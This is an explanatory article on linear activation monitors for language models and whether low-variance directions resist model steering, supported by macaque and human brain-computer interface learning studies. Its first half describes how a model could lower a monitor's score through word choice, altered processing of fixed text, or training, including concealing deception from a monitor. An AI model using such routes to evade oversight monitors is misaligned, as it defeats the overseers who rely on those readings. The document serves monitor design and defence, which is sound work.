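# Choosing activation monitor directions that a language model cannot easily steer

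## What an activation monitor reads and how a model could change the reading

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and flags internal states that resemble ones its builders want to detect, such as the state that accompanies a request for help with a cyberattack. It reads the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. This takes little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and it may reveal information that the written output leaves out.

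Many of these monitors are linear, which means they measure activations along one chosen direction. Builders usually choose the direction that best separates known bad cases from known good ones. But language models can, to some extent, shift their own activations, and a direction that works well on ordinary examples may be one along which they can do so easily. Some researchers therefore propose that monitors use directions along which the model has little control over its activations. The idea has a precedent in brain-computer interface experiments, where animals quickly learn to move a cursor with some patterns of neural activity but not with others.

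### The residual stream and the linear probe

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a vector, h, called the residual stream. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, describe it as a shared channel between the parts of the network. The vector starts as a code for the token and its position. In each layer, attention heads read the vectors of the current token and all earlier tokens, while a multilayer perceptron reads only the current token's vector. Both add their results to h. Since every layer writes into the same space, one can follow a single direction from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in that study, h has 4,096 entries and there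 are 32 layers.

A linear probe turns this vector into one number:

score = w · h + b

The monitor's score is w · h + b, where w is the monitor direction, h is the model's activation vector and b is a constant offset. With w = (0.6, −0.8), h = (5, 1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2. Changes in h at right angles to w don't change the score, so the monitor reads only one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Some monitors average this score over all the tokens of a prompt, and others keep a running average while the model writes.

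There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so that a score of 1.2 becomes 0.77, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples as closely as possible. The cruder difference-of-means method averages the activations of the examples that have the property and subtracts the average of those that lack it. If the two averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (3, 0). Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built directions for everyday concepts in roughly this way in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026). For bread, they took the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words.

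The choice of method affects which directions a monitor reads. Difference of means ignores how widely activations vary within each group. Logistic regression takes this spread into account, so it can rely on a direction in which activations vary little, where a small gap between the groups is dependable. In practice, builders add a penalty on large weights, which discourages this because such a direction needs a large weight to have much effect. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got their best results on raw activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o with a very strong penalty. A probe like this will tend to favour directions in which activations vary a lot, unless the builder rescales the activations first.

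A probe becomes a monitor once it has an alarm threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless but suspicious-looking security question. At that threshold, their simplest linear probe on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 1% of ordinary short requests and missed about 14% of short attack requests.

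This work fed into probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which a linear probe read every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a larger classifier. Together, the two flagged 0.05% for refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause an answer mid-stream while a separate check runs. All three systems are meant to detect misuse by users, so their published error rates don't measure how well the probes would work against a model that shifts its own activations.

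### Variance, separation and detection

Principal component analysis describes how a set of activations spreads out. The first principal component (PC) is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance. For example, if the variances along three components are 60, 30 and 10, the first explains 60%. Late components are low-variance directions, along which activations on ordinary inputs vary little.

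Principal components are computed from a particular set of activations, so they can change when the texts change. Ji-An and colleagues fitted theirs on 600 short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. Activations that vary little along a direction for those sentences might vary a lot along it for computer code. A sample of 600 points can vary along at most 599 independent directions, so it would show no variation in most of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's activation space.

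Some monitoring methods use the direction along which activations vary most. One that Tillman and Mossing tested prompts the model to consider the property being monitored, takes the differences between the activations of pairs of examples, and uses the first principal component of those differences as the monitor direction. It needs labels only to determine which end of the direction corresponds to the property. The method relies on the property being the main thing that varies between examples, given the right prompt.

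To judge whether a direction is useful, a builder needs to know its separation, d′, as well as its variance. Separation is the distance between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. If harmful cases average 5, harmless ones average 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.5, then d′ = 2. Kowalski and colleagues divide by the baseline group's standard deviation, while other authors pool the standard deviations of both groups. The two methods give the same answer when the standard deviations are equal.

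Two further measures describe how well the monitor detects harmful cases. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If harmful cases score 3 and 5 and harmless cases score 1 and 4, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of harmful cases above a threshold that only 1% of harmless cases exceed. If 10 of 1,000 harmless cases and 60 of 100 harmful cases exceed the threshold, the detection rate is 60%.

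When both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ fixes the other two:

| Separation (d′) | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

A monitor with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.92 still misses nearly two thirds of true cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Kowalski and colleagues note that real deployments use much stricter limits than 1%, so the last column is probably closer to practice.

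The control effect is the gap, in standard deviations, between a model's scores when it is told to raise them and its scores when it is told to lower them. It is on the same scale as d′ if both use the same standard deviation, so the table also shows how much detection falls when a model lowers its score. For example, a model that lowers its score by one standard deviation in harmful cases reduces a d′ of 3 to 2, and detection at 1% false alarms falls from 75% to 37%.

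### Three ways a reading can move

If the probe is fixed, the score depends on the words the monitor reads, the text before them, and the model's weights.

The most obvious way for a model to change the reading is to write different words, because each word it produces is fed back in as input and produces its own activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the same inputs through three models, varying the batch size and number format, which changes only the rounding, and compared the verdicts of probes for sentiment and spam. During generation, 0.12–0.15% of verdicts flipped when two runs had produced the same tokens, and 12.9% flipped when rounding had led to different wording. The higher rate shows how readily a verdict changes with the text, even when nobody is trying to steer it. The lower rate doesn't indicate what a deliberate change in processing could do, because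 rounding errors are tiny.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors trained to tell whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Monitors with access to the original run reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. When the model instead reprocessed the same words in a different chat format, monitors trained on that version still reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those trained on a paraphrase reached 0.87 to 0.91. These monitors were adapters that read the whole context and were trained separately for each version, so the results don't show how far the score along one fixed direction would shift. They do suggest that most of what a monitor can learn is in the words, which would make the choice of words a powerful way to change the monitor's reading.

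In free-text control, a model changes the monitor's score while choosing its own words. Whether this counts as evasion depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect harmful output and the model writes something harmless instead, the lower score is correct. But with a deception monitor, the wording may help conceal the deception. A test of free-text control therefore has to check whether the monitored property is still present after the score changes. Ji-An and colleagues add that a model can choose its words less freely when its output faces a second check.

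A model may also process the same words differently. Attention heads draw on all earlier tokens, so an instruction or reasoning earlier in the context can alter the activations over a sentence without changing its words. Measuring this fixed-text control requires holding the words constant. Kowalski and colleagues told models to think or not to think about an unrelated concept while copying a given sentence, and they discarded trials in which the copy strayed too far from the original. The monitors scored only the activations over the copied sentence. Apart from the effect of any small copying errors, a difference in score between the two instructions then has to come from the processing. This kind of control worries people more because someone reading the sentence alone would see nothing odd.

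Training can also change the reading, because it changes the model's weights and therefore its activations, while the monitor's direction w stays fixed. Kowalski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models reshaped their activations and evaded probes. Experiments on a model with frozen weights can't rule this out, however many prompts they try, since a few thousand training steps may shift a reading that no prompt could. Ruling it out requires testing the same direction before and after training. It also helps to train a fresh probe on the updated model. If the fresh probe works and the old one fails, the property has moved to another direction. If both fail, the property may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it. Ji-An and colleagues draw a similar distinction between animal studies and their own. They point out that the animals often practise for hours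 or days, long enough for their synapses to change, while the language models in their study learned only from examples in the prompt.

### The proposal and its difficulty

The suggestion to choose directions that the model controls poorly comes, in this form, from Ji-An and colleagues. They found that models could shift their activations more along early principal components than along late ones, and wrote that monitoring "should focus on directions that are less controllable by LLMs". They saw a parallel in animals, which learn new mappings more readily within the intrinsic manifold, the low-dimensional space that holds most of the shared variation of a recorded neural population.

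The proposal is attractive partly because a single principal component analysis ranks all the candidate directions by variance, whereas measuring control takes an experiment for each one. But low variance is only a proxy for poor control. In the same experiments, the direction with the clearest meaning was the one that logistic regression had found for telling moral from immoral sentences, and the control effect was largest on that direction, larger even than on the first principal component. A builder who wants to detect a meaningful property may therefore find that the best direction for detecting it is the one the model moves most easily, and that a direction the model can hardly move carries little information about the property.

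It isn't clear how serious this is in general. Separation is a ratio, so a low-variance direction can still be informative. A gap of 0.2 between two groups with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the same d′ as a gap of 20 with a standard deviation of 10. Rounding noise won't necessarily obscure the small gap either, since Khatri found that such noise tends to be smaller along the components where the data vary less. The reading along a useful direction has to change when the property is present, but the builder also needs it to stay the same when the model tries to hide the property. The builder can't tell from a direction's variance, or from its separation on ordinary examples, whether it meets both requirements.

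Suppose two directions again have bell-shaped scores. The first has a d′ of 3, but the model can lower its score by two standard deviations. The second has a d′ of only 2, but the model can lower its score by only half a standard deviation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the first direction catches 75% of true cases if the model leaves its activations alone and 9% if the model lowers its score as far as it can. The second catches 37% and 20%, respectively.

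## Which cursor mappings animals learn within a session

Ji-An and colleagues' parallel with animals goes back to an experiment on two macaques. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained the monkeys to move a cursor with the activity of neurons in the motor cortex, then changed the rule that turned this activity into cursor movement. The monkeys recovered well from some changes and poorly from others, depending on how the new rule related to the activity patterns the neurons already produced.

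A brain-computer interface suits this question because the experimenter chooses how neural activity moves the cursor. Nobody knows exactly how each neuron contributes to ordinary arm movement. With the cursor, the researchers knew which activity would solve the task and could check whether the animals produced it. A monitor builder is in a similar position, since a linear monitor's score is a weighted sum of activity and the cursor's velocity is two such sums, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement.

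### From neurons to a cursor

Each monkey had a grid of 96 electrodes in the arm area of the primary motor cortex, and 85 to 91 of them gave usable signals on a given day. The researchers call the signal from one electrode a unit. They counted each unit's spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons, in 45-millisecond steps. The activity at each step was a list of 85 to 91 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions.

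Neurons that share inputs tend to rise and fall together, so the points don't fill this space evenly. To find the part they do occupy, Sadtler and colleagues recorded 80 calibration trials at the start of each day and fitted a statistical model called factor analysis:

u = Λz + noise

Here u is the list of spike counts, rescaled so that each unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and z is a list of ten hidden factors. Each column of the matrix Λ is the pattern across units that one factor produces. The noise is independent across units. The intrinsic manifold is the flat, ten-dimensional space of all patterns that Λz can produce.

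Principal component analysis ranks directions by total variance, including fluctuations unique to one unit, while factor analysis treats those fluctuations as noise and keeps only the variation that units share. A direction can therefore lie outside an intrinsic manifold found by factor analysis even though activity varies a fair amount along it.

The researchers used ten dimensions every day for consistency. Their later estimates of the best number for each day ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged 9.8, but on 78 of 88 days the ten-dimensional model fitted almost as well as the best one. They point out that a wrong number would have weakened their result, because some mappings would have had the wrong label.

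The decoder first estimated the ten factors from the spike counts, then used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings, to turn the factors into a velocity. The two stages together amount to

v(t) = M₁ v(t−1) + M₂ u(t)

where v is the cursor's velocity. M₁ leaves the previous velocity almost unchanged, so the cursor keeps most of its motion, and each new set of spike counts adds a small push, M₂u. M₂ has two rows, each with one weight per unit.

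On each trial the cursor started in the centre of the screen, and one of eight surrounding targets appeared. The monkey earned juice if it moved the cursor to the target within 7.5 seconds. With the original mapping, which the researchers fitted to be easy to use, the monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second.

### Two ways to change the mapping

After several hundred trials, the researchers switched to a new mapping without a pause. On some days the new mapping was a within-manifold perturbation, which shuffled the ten factors before they entered the Kalman filter, so a pattern that used to push the cursor left might now push it up. The decoder still used the same ten patterns, and the monkey could regain control by using familiar patterns for new movements.

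On other days, the experimenters shuffled the units before the factor stage, so the decoder treated one unit's spikes as if they came from another. This is called an outside-manifold perturbation. To control the cursor well, the monkey had to make the units' firing rates rise and fall together in combinations they didn't normally show.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose three neurons produce two natural patterns. In pattern A, their firing departs from its average by (−2, 1, 2), and in pattern B by (2, 2, 1). All ordinary activity is a mixture of A and B, so it lies in a plane, which is the intrinsic manifold. A third pattern, N = (1, −2, 2), is at right angles to both and never occurs. The cursor moves along a line, and its velocity under the original mapping is the amount of pattern A:

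v = (−2u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃) / 9

Swapping the two factors makes the velocity equal to the amount of pattern B:

v = (2u₁ + 2u₂ + u₃) / 9

Swapping neurons 1 and 2 in the original mapping gives something else:

v = (u₁ − 2u₂ + 2u₃) / 9

The three patterns then move the cursor as follows:

| Activity | Original mapping | Factors swapped (within-manifold) | Neurons swapped (outside-manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
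| Pattern A (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern B (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern N (1, −2, 2), never seen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the factor swap, the animal has to use B where it used A. After the neuron swap, no mixture of A and B moves the cursor. To move it, the animal would have to raise the activity of neurons 1 and 3 while lowering that of neuron 2. Yet the two new mappings are equally far from the original, since each is at right angles to it and uses weights of the same sizes.

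The real perturbations were less extreme, because Sadtler and colleagues wanted mappings that required learning but that the monkeys could plausibly learn. For each target, they averaged the activity from trials with the original mapping and calculated how it would push the cursor under each candidate mapping. They kept candidates that turned the push by a moderate angle, typically between about 20 and 44 degrees, without making it too weak. They considered all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten factors. Ninety units have more than 10¹⁰⁰ orderings, so for the first monkey, J, they drew six million at random for each session.

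### What the monkeys learned

Monkey J then had 600 trials with the new mapping and monkey L had 400. The researchers tracked the success rate and the time taken to reach the target, expressing both in standard deviations so that the two could be combined. Their learning score measures how far performance moved from its level in the first 50 trials with the new mapping back towards its level with the original one, as a fraction of the full distance between those levels. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For example, if both measures worsen by two standard deviations, then the success rate recovers fully and the time recovers by half, the score is 0.75.

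Each session's score came from its best block of 50 trials. Choosing the best of up to 12 blocks raises the score somewhat even when an animal learns nothing, but it does so for both kinds of mapping.

Both monkeys regained good control with within-manifold mappings, but their performance with outside-manifold mappings stayed impaired. The table lists the number of sessions analysed and the P values for the difference between the two kinds of mapping. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds were equal.

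| | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
| Within-manifold sessions | 28 | 14 |
| Outside-manifold sessions | 39 | 15 |
| P, learning score | below 0.000001 | below 0.001 |
| P, gain in success rate | below 0.001 | 0.088 |
| P, gain in time to target | below 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| P, after-effect | below 0.001 | above 0.05 |

The after-effect is a brief drop in performance when the original mapping returns, and it suggests that the animal has learned something it now has to undo. Both monkeys tended to show larger after-effects following within-manifold sessions, though the difference was clear only in monkey J.

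Sadtler and colleagues plot the learning scores as histograms and mark the averages with lines, but don't give their numerical values. The scores varied widely within each kind of mapping, and the monkeys learned a few outside-manifold mappings readily. One explanation they offer is that the calibration task was too simple to bring out every pattern the neurons could produce, so some mappings labelled as outside the manifold were really inside it. The researchers also excluded sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new mapping. For monkey J, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions but only 2 of 30 within-manifold ones. If J stopped trying because those mappings were too hard, the exclusions make the difference in learning between the two kinds of mapping look smaller than it was.

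The researchers checked whether the outside-manifold mappings were harder to begin with or further from the original, either of which might explain the difference in learning. The two kinds of mapping had similar initial drops in performance, similar angles between the old and new control spaces, and similar average changes required in each unit's preferred direction of movement. The control spaces are the planes that the two rows of M₂ span, and the angles between them mostly fell between 40 and 80 degrees. Across the three measures and two monkeys, the P values ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. With only 29 sessions for monkey L, a test could miss a modest difference, but the same sessions were enough to show a clear difference in learning.

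Another possible explanation is that outside-manifold perturbations left monkey J far more possibilities to explore. Its within-manifold perturbations changed the mapping within 10 dimensions, while its outside-manifold perturbations shuffled 39 units on average. For monkey L, the researchers put the most active units into ten equal groups and shuffled the groups, which gave exactly as many outside-manifold candidates as within-manifold ones. L still learned the within-manifold mappings better. L's data are the cleaner test because the numbers of candidates matched, although J supplied more data.

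The monkeys barely moved their hands during either kind of session, so hand movements don't explain the gap. Neither animal got better at learning new mappings over months of taking part.

### Reusing a fixed set of patterns

Even with within-manifold mappings, the monkeys remained slower than they had been with the original mapping. To find out why, the same group later analyzed 48 within-manifold sessions from three macaques, including J and L. They considered three ways the monkeys' neural activity could have changed. The animals could have produced new patterns within the manifold that pushed the cursor as hard as possible under the new mapping. They could have increased their activity along factors that now influenced the cursor less and reduced it along factors that now influenced it more. Or they could have kept their existing patterns and used them for different movements.

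The researchers compared the last 50 trials with the original mapping to the best 50 with the new one. The overall set of patterns had hardly changed, but patterns that used to accompany one intended movement now accompanied another, as the third account predicts. That account also correctly predicted how much longer the monkeys would take to reach the targets after learning than they had with the original mapping. The best possible new patterns would have made them considerably faster. There was weak evidence that some new patterns helped in sessions with more learning, but reusing old patterns explained most of the improvement.

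The three-neuron example shows why reuse limits learning. Suppose that in ordinary activity the amount of pattern A ranges from −3 to 3, and the amount of pattern B only from −1 to 1. The original mapping uses A to move the cursor, so the animal can reach a speed of 3. After the factor swap, the mapping uses B, and the animal can still move the cursor both ways, but only at speeds up to 1. To go faster, it would have to produce more of pattern B than it ever has, which would be inside the manifold but outside its existing repertoire.

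Such a limit would matter less for a monitor than for a cursor. A small range makes a cursor slow but doesn't necessarily weaken a monitor, because separation is measured in standard deviations. And a subject that only reuses old patterns could still defeat a monitor if it can produce a familiar, harmless-looking pattern while doing something harmful.

### Activity that doesn't move the cursor

The mapping uses only two of the manifold's ten dimensions, so activity in the other eight can change without moving the cursor. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) studied activity in those eight dimensions. They call the two dimensions that move the cursor output-potent and the other eight output-null. If animals controlled each dimension separately, they could hold output-potent activity steady while varying output-null activity freely.

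The researchers used 42 sessions from three macaques, each with an original mapping followed by a within-manifold perturbation. They tested several hypotheses about output-null activity by using each one to predict the distribution of that activity under the second mapping. The predictions could use all the activity recorded under the first mapping, but only the output-potent activity recorded under the second. An error of 0% means a perfect match, and 100% means a complete mismatch. Because the data were limited, even a correct hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7%.

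| Hypothesis about output-null activity | Average error |
|---|---|
| The neurons fire as few spikes as the movement allows | 73.2% |
| All activity within the neurons' normal range is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to one fixed pattern | 30.9% |
| Activity varies as it did before, whatever the movement | 23.8% |
| The animal starts from its old pattern for the movement and corrects only the output-potent part | 17.4% |
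| Activity depends on the output-potent activity in the same way as before | 13.4% |

The last hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 sessions. It means that the dimensions are coupled, so when an animal changed its activity in the two dimensions that moved the cursor, its activity in the other eight changed predictably. This held even for dimensions that had moved the cursor under the first mapping but not under the second. Activity along those dimensions varied only slightly less than before.

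If language models had a similar coupling, a model that lowered its score along one direction would also shift its activations along others, and a second monitor might detect this shift. But the monkeys had no reason to break the coupling, because they earned juice for reaching targets regardless of their activity in the output-null dimensions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they could have learned to control those dimensions separately.

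### Human participants steering an avatar

A study with human participants comes closer to a monitor builder's choice because it compared directions by variance. Busch, Fincke and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of it in *Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback*. Twenty people lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and guided an avatar to a target in a virtual world. In the first session they used a joystick. The researchers used T-PHATE, a method for noisy data that change over time, to build a 20-dimensional description of each person's activity from the scans of brain regions involved in navigation.

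In later sessions, brain activity helped to turn the avatar. The scanner took an image every two seconds, and the computer used one component of the 20-dimensional description to calculate an angle. Everyone began with the component that captured the most variance. In the next two sessions, they used the components with the second most and the least variance, in an order that varied between people. Busch and colleagues call the mapping that used the least-variance component "off-manifold", although that component belongs to the same 20-dimensional description. It is therefore roughly the kind of low-variance direction relevant to this topic, and it differs from the outside-manifold mappings in the macaque study.

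The computer gave brain activity more control over the avatar when a participant did well and less when they did badly. Brain activity's share of control grew significantly during sessions with the two high-variance components but not with the least-variance one. Brain activity also came to vary more along each high-variance component while participants trained on it.

A later preprint on the experiment, *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, concludes that participants couldn't regain control when the new mapping was off-manifold. The full study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, according to SciTechDaily. In the University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026), Aaron Batista, a senior author of the macaque study, welcomes the human study as evidence that the same principles apply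 to people. The article describes participants as making little progress with the off-manifold mapping. This wording is safer than the preprint's because one session without significant learning doesn't show that someone can't learn.

Measurement noise could also explain the failure. fMRI is noisy, and the component with the least variance may contain proportionally more noise. If so, the avatar's turns would have depended less on what the participants did, and they would have had trouble learning even if their brains could produce the right activity. A monitor can read a language model's activations almost exactly, so this explanation wouldn't apply to a model. A low-variance direction could therefore be easier for a model to control than for a person in a scanner.

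### From a cursor mapping to a monitor direction

The macaque experiments measured learning over a few hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suggested that several days of practice might have changed the result. The monkeys also saw the cursor respond continuously and received a reward for each target they reached, so they could improve by trial and error. A language model under a deployed monitor would normally see neither its score nor a reward for changing it. But training that rewarded low scores would provide such a reward, over far more attempts than a monkey makes in a session.

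The main comparison involved two animals, with a third in the later studies. The small P values show that the difference was consistent from session to session in those animals, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would vary across other animals or brain areas.

The within-manifold perturbations did not compare high-variance directions with low-variance ones. Sadtler writes in his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Neural Basis of Learning Using Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2014), that the shuffled factors were not ranked by how much variance they explained. All ten changed by similar amounts as the monkey aimed at different targets, whereas ranked factors would have run from a strong first dimension to a weak last one, much like principal components. The experiment therefore can't show whether the 500th principal component is harder to control than the fifth.

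An outside-manifold mapping consisted of two weighted sums over dozens of units, and the researchers chose it so that ordinary activity still moved the cursor. The monkeys struggled to move it accurately towards eight different targets. To evade a linear monitor, a model only has to lower one number, so a partial overlap between the monitor direction and the model's ordinary activity may be enough. In the three-neuron example, a monitor direction halfway between pattern A, which is common, and pattern N, which never occurs, lies outside the manifold, at 45 degrees to it. Producing pattern A still moves the score 71% as far as it would if the monitor direction were A itself, and the animal doesn't need to learn a new pattern to do it.

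## Why some mappings are hard to learn and what longer practice changes

Monkeys that fail to learn an outside-manifold mapping in an afternoon can learn one with a week or more of practice. How this applies to monitors depends on why such mappings are hard at first. Neuroscientists have offered several explanations, which differ in which part of the brain can change. This distinction also matters for language models because a prompt changes only a model's inputs, while training changes its weights.

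### Practice over days

Oby, Golub and colleagues tested longer practice in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), using the same kind of cursor task as Sadtler and colleagues. They started with an easy mapping, then introduced one that required neural activity patterns the monkeys didn't yet produce. The monkeys practised over several days and thousands of trials while the researchers raised the difficulty in steps. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, Aaron Batista reports that a monkey could control the cursor after a week.

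*How learning unfolds in the brain* (Hennig, Oby and colleagues, 2021) compares the share of new patterns on the first day with the share on the last. A pattern counts as new if it did not appear in recordings from before the animal began learning. The first day is needed as a baseline because no recording captures every pattern an animal can already produce, so some patterns will look new even without learning. With practice, the monkeys' repertoire grew in ways that improved cursor control, and the correlations between neurons changed. The repertoire and the correlations had both stayed nearly constant in the single-day experiments.

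According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill*, the new patterns caused the new behaviour. The researchers chose the mapping, so they could calculate how each pattern would move the cursor, but they couldn't tell from the cursor what had changed in the brain to make those patterns possible.

Another experiment suggests that fast and slow learning are separate processes. In a study that Hennig and colleagues review, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that a few hours of learning and several weeks of it produced distinct changes in neural activity. The fast changes seemed to reduce errors in the cursor's direction, while the slow ones seemed to raise the rate of reward.

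The intrinsic manifold measured on the first day therefore helps predict what an animal can learn quickly, but not what it can eventually learn. Similarly, the variance a monitor builder measures before a model's next round of training may not predict which directions the model can learn to steer during that training.

### Controlling a single neuron

Some experiments seem to conflict with the idea that a manifold limits fast learning. Fetz and Baker (1973) rewarded monkeys for raising the firing rate of one neuron while lowering that of another. The monkeys often managed this within minutes, and they adapted within tens of minutes when the researchers swapped the two neurons' roles. In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, Patel and colleagues (2021) linked the firing rate of one neuron in a memory area to the position of a box on a screen. All the participants learned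 to raise the firing rate, and as they did, the neuron's firing became less correlated with that of its neighbours.

A single neuron is often not hard to control, even though it looks like an arbitrary direction in activity space. The three-neuron example from the macaque experiments shows why. Pattern A, which was common, changed the neurons' firing by (−2, 1, 2). Its reverse, (2, −1, −2), raises neuron 1 by 2 and lowers neuron 2 by 1, which Fetz and Baker's task would reward. The direction "neuron 1 minus neuron 2" is at 45 degrees to the manifold, but the animal can move along it without producing a new activity pattern.

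The task is harder when two neurons' activity nearly always rises and falls together, because few familiar patterns raise one without the other. Clancy and colleagues (2014) studied mice that had to raise the activity of one small group of neurons above that of another. The mice tended to do worse the more strongly the two groups' activity was correlated beforehand.

Builders sometimes monitor individual neurons or other narrow features inside a language model, but monitoring a single unit doesn't by itself make the reading hard for the model to change.

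### A fixed circuit with few adjustable inputs

One explanation for the short-term limit is that the connections within motor cortex stay the same during a session, and the animal changes only the commands motor cortex receives from elsewhere in the brain. Neuroscientists call this re-aiming. If the activity for a leftward reach now moves the cursor up, the animal learns to intend a leftward reach to move the cursor up. Commands for reaching have few dimensions, so the animal has only a few numbers to adjust. Trial and error can work with two numbers, but it would be extremely slow if the animal had to tune trillions of synapses separately.

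In simulations of re-aiming, a randomly connected network stands in for motor cortex and a short list of numbers, θ, serves as the command. For each target, a search looks for the command that minimises

|y(θ) − y*|² + γ × (cost of the input activity)

Here y(θ) is the cursor velocity that the command produces, y* is the desired velocity, and γ sets how heavily the search penalises strong inputs. When the search could adjust only two numbers, nearly all the patterns the network could reach lay within its eight-dimensional manifold. The search found good commands for within-manifold mappings, but the cursor velocities for outside-manifold mappings usually fell far short of y*.

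When the search could adjust about 15 to 20 numbers, it controlled outside-manifold mappings as accurately as it had controlled within-manifold ones with two. The monkeys in the week-long experiment might therefore have learned to use more of the available commands, without any rewiring of the motor cortex. Adjusting 20 numbers by trial and error takes much longer than adjusting two, which would explain why they needed days.

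The simulations also led to a prediction that the researchers could test on existing data. Firing rates can't fall below zero, so a population's activity has more room to grow than to shrink. Under a new mapping, this should make the cursor move faster towards some targets than others, and the researchers could work out the faster direction from average firing rates. In 46 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys, the cursor did tend to make more progress in the predicted directions. The correlation between progress and the angle from the predicted direction was −0.41, compared with −0.66 in the simulations. This supports the account, although the angle explained only about 17% of the variation in progress.

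### Error signals that miss the needed change

Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, took the opposite approach and let the connections within the simulated motor cortex change. They attribute the limit on learning to the signal that guides those changes. Whether a neuron should fire more or less to correct an error depends on its weight in the new mapping. The animal sees that the cursor went the wrong way but not the weights, so it has to learn how to turn that error into corrections for its neurons. In the simulations, a learned error signal of this kind reproduced the difference in how well the two types of mapping are learned. Simulations that supply an accurate signal and let the internal connections change can learn both types.

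The 2021 review by Hennig and colleagues gives a calculation that shows how error signals could go wrong. Suppose the brain tries small random variations on its current activity, ε, and observes the change in performance, p, that follows each one. It then moves its activity in the direction

d = average of p × ε

Patterns that improved performance pull the activity towards themselves, and patterns that harmed it push the activity away. If performance changes in proportion to g · ε, where g is the direction of steepest improvement, the average works out to

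d = Σg

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the variations. The estimate equals the true direction of improvement multiplied by how much the activity already varies.

For example, activity might vary independently along three perpendicular directions, with variances 9, 1 and 0, while moving along each would help equally. The true direction of improvement would be (1, 1, 1), but the estimate would be (9, 1, 0), so the animal would learn quickly along the first direction, slowly along the second and not at all along the third. A brain that corrected for the covariance of its activity could rescale the second entry to match the first, but it would have no information about the third.

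This explanation gives the strongest reason to expect that low variance makes a direction hard to control. It applies to subjects that must discover the effect of each change by trying it.

### Limits set by the circuit's dynamics

Even if the subject knows which pattern it needs, the circuit may make that pattern hard to produce. A simple version of the problem is

r(t+1) = W r(t) + G c(t)

where r is the activity of the neurons, W holds the connections among them, c is the input, and G determines which neurons the input reaches. A brief input first moves the activity along G. One step later its effect has passed through the connections and lies along WG, then along W²G, and so on. Controllability measures how easily inputs can move the activity in a given direction.

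Suppose an animal controls an input that reaches only neuron 1, neuron 1 passes half of its activity to neuron 2, and neuron 2 passes 1% of its activity to neuron 3. An input of size 1 then moves neuron 1 by 1, neuron 2 by 0.5 and neuron 3 by 0.005. Moving neuron 3 by 1 would take an input of 200. Neuron 3 could still vary a lot for another reason, such as a source of activity that the animal can't adjust, while neuron 2 could vary very little because the animal rarely uses the input.

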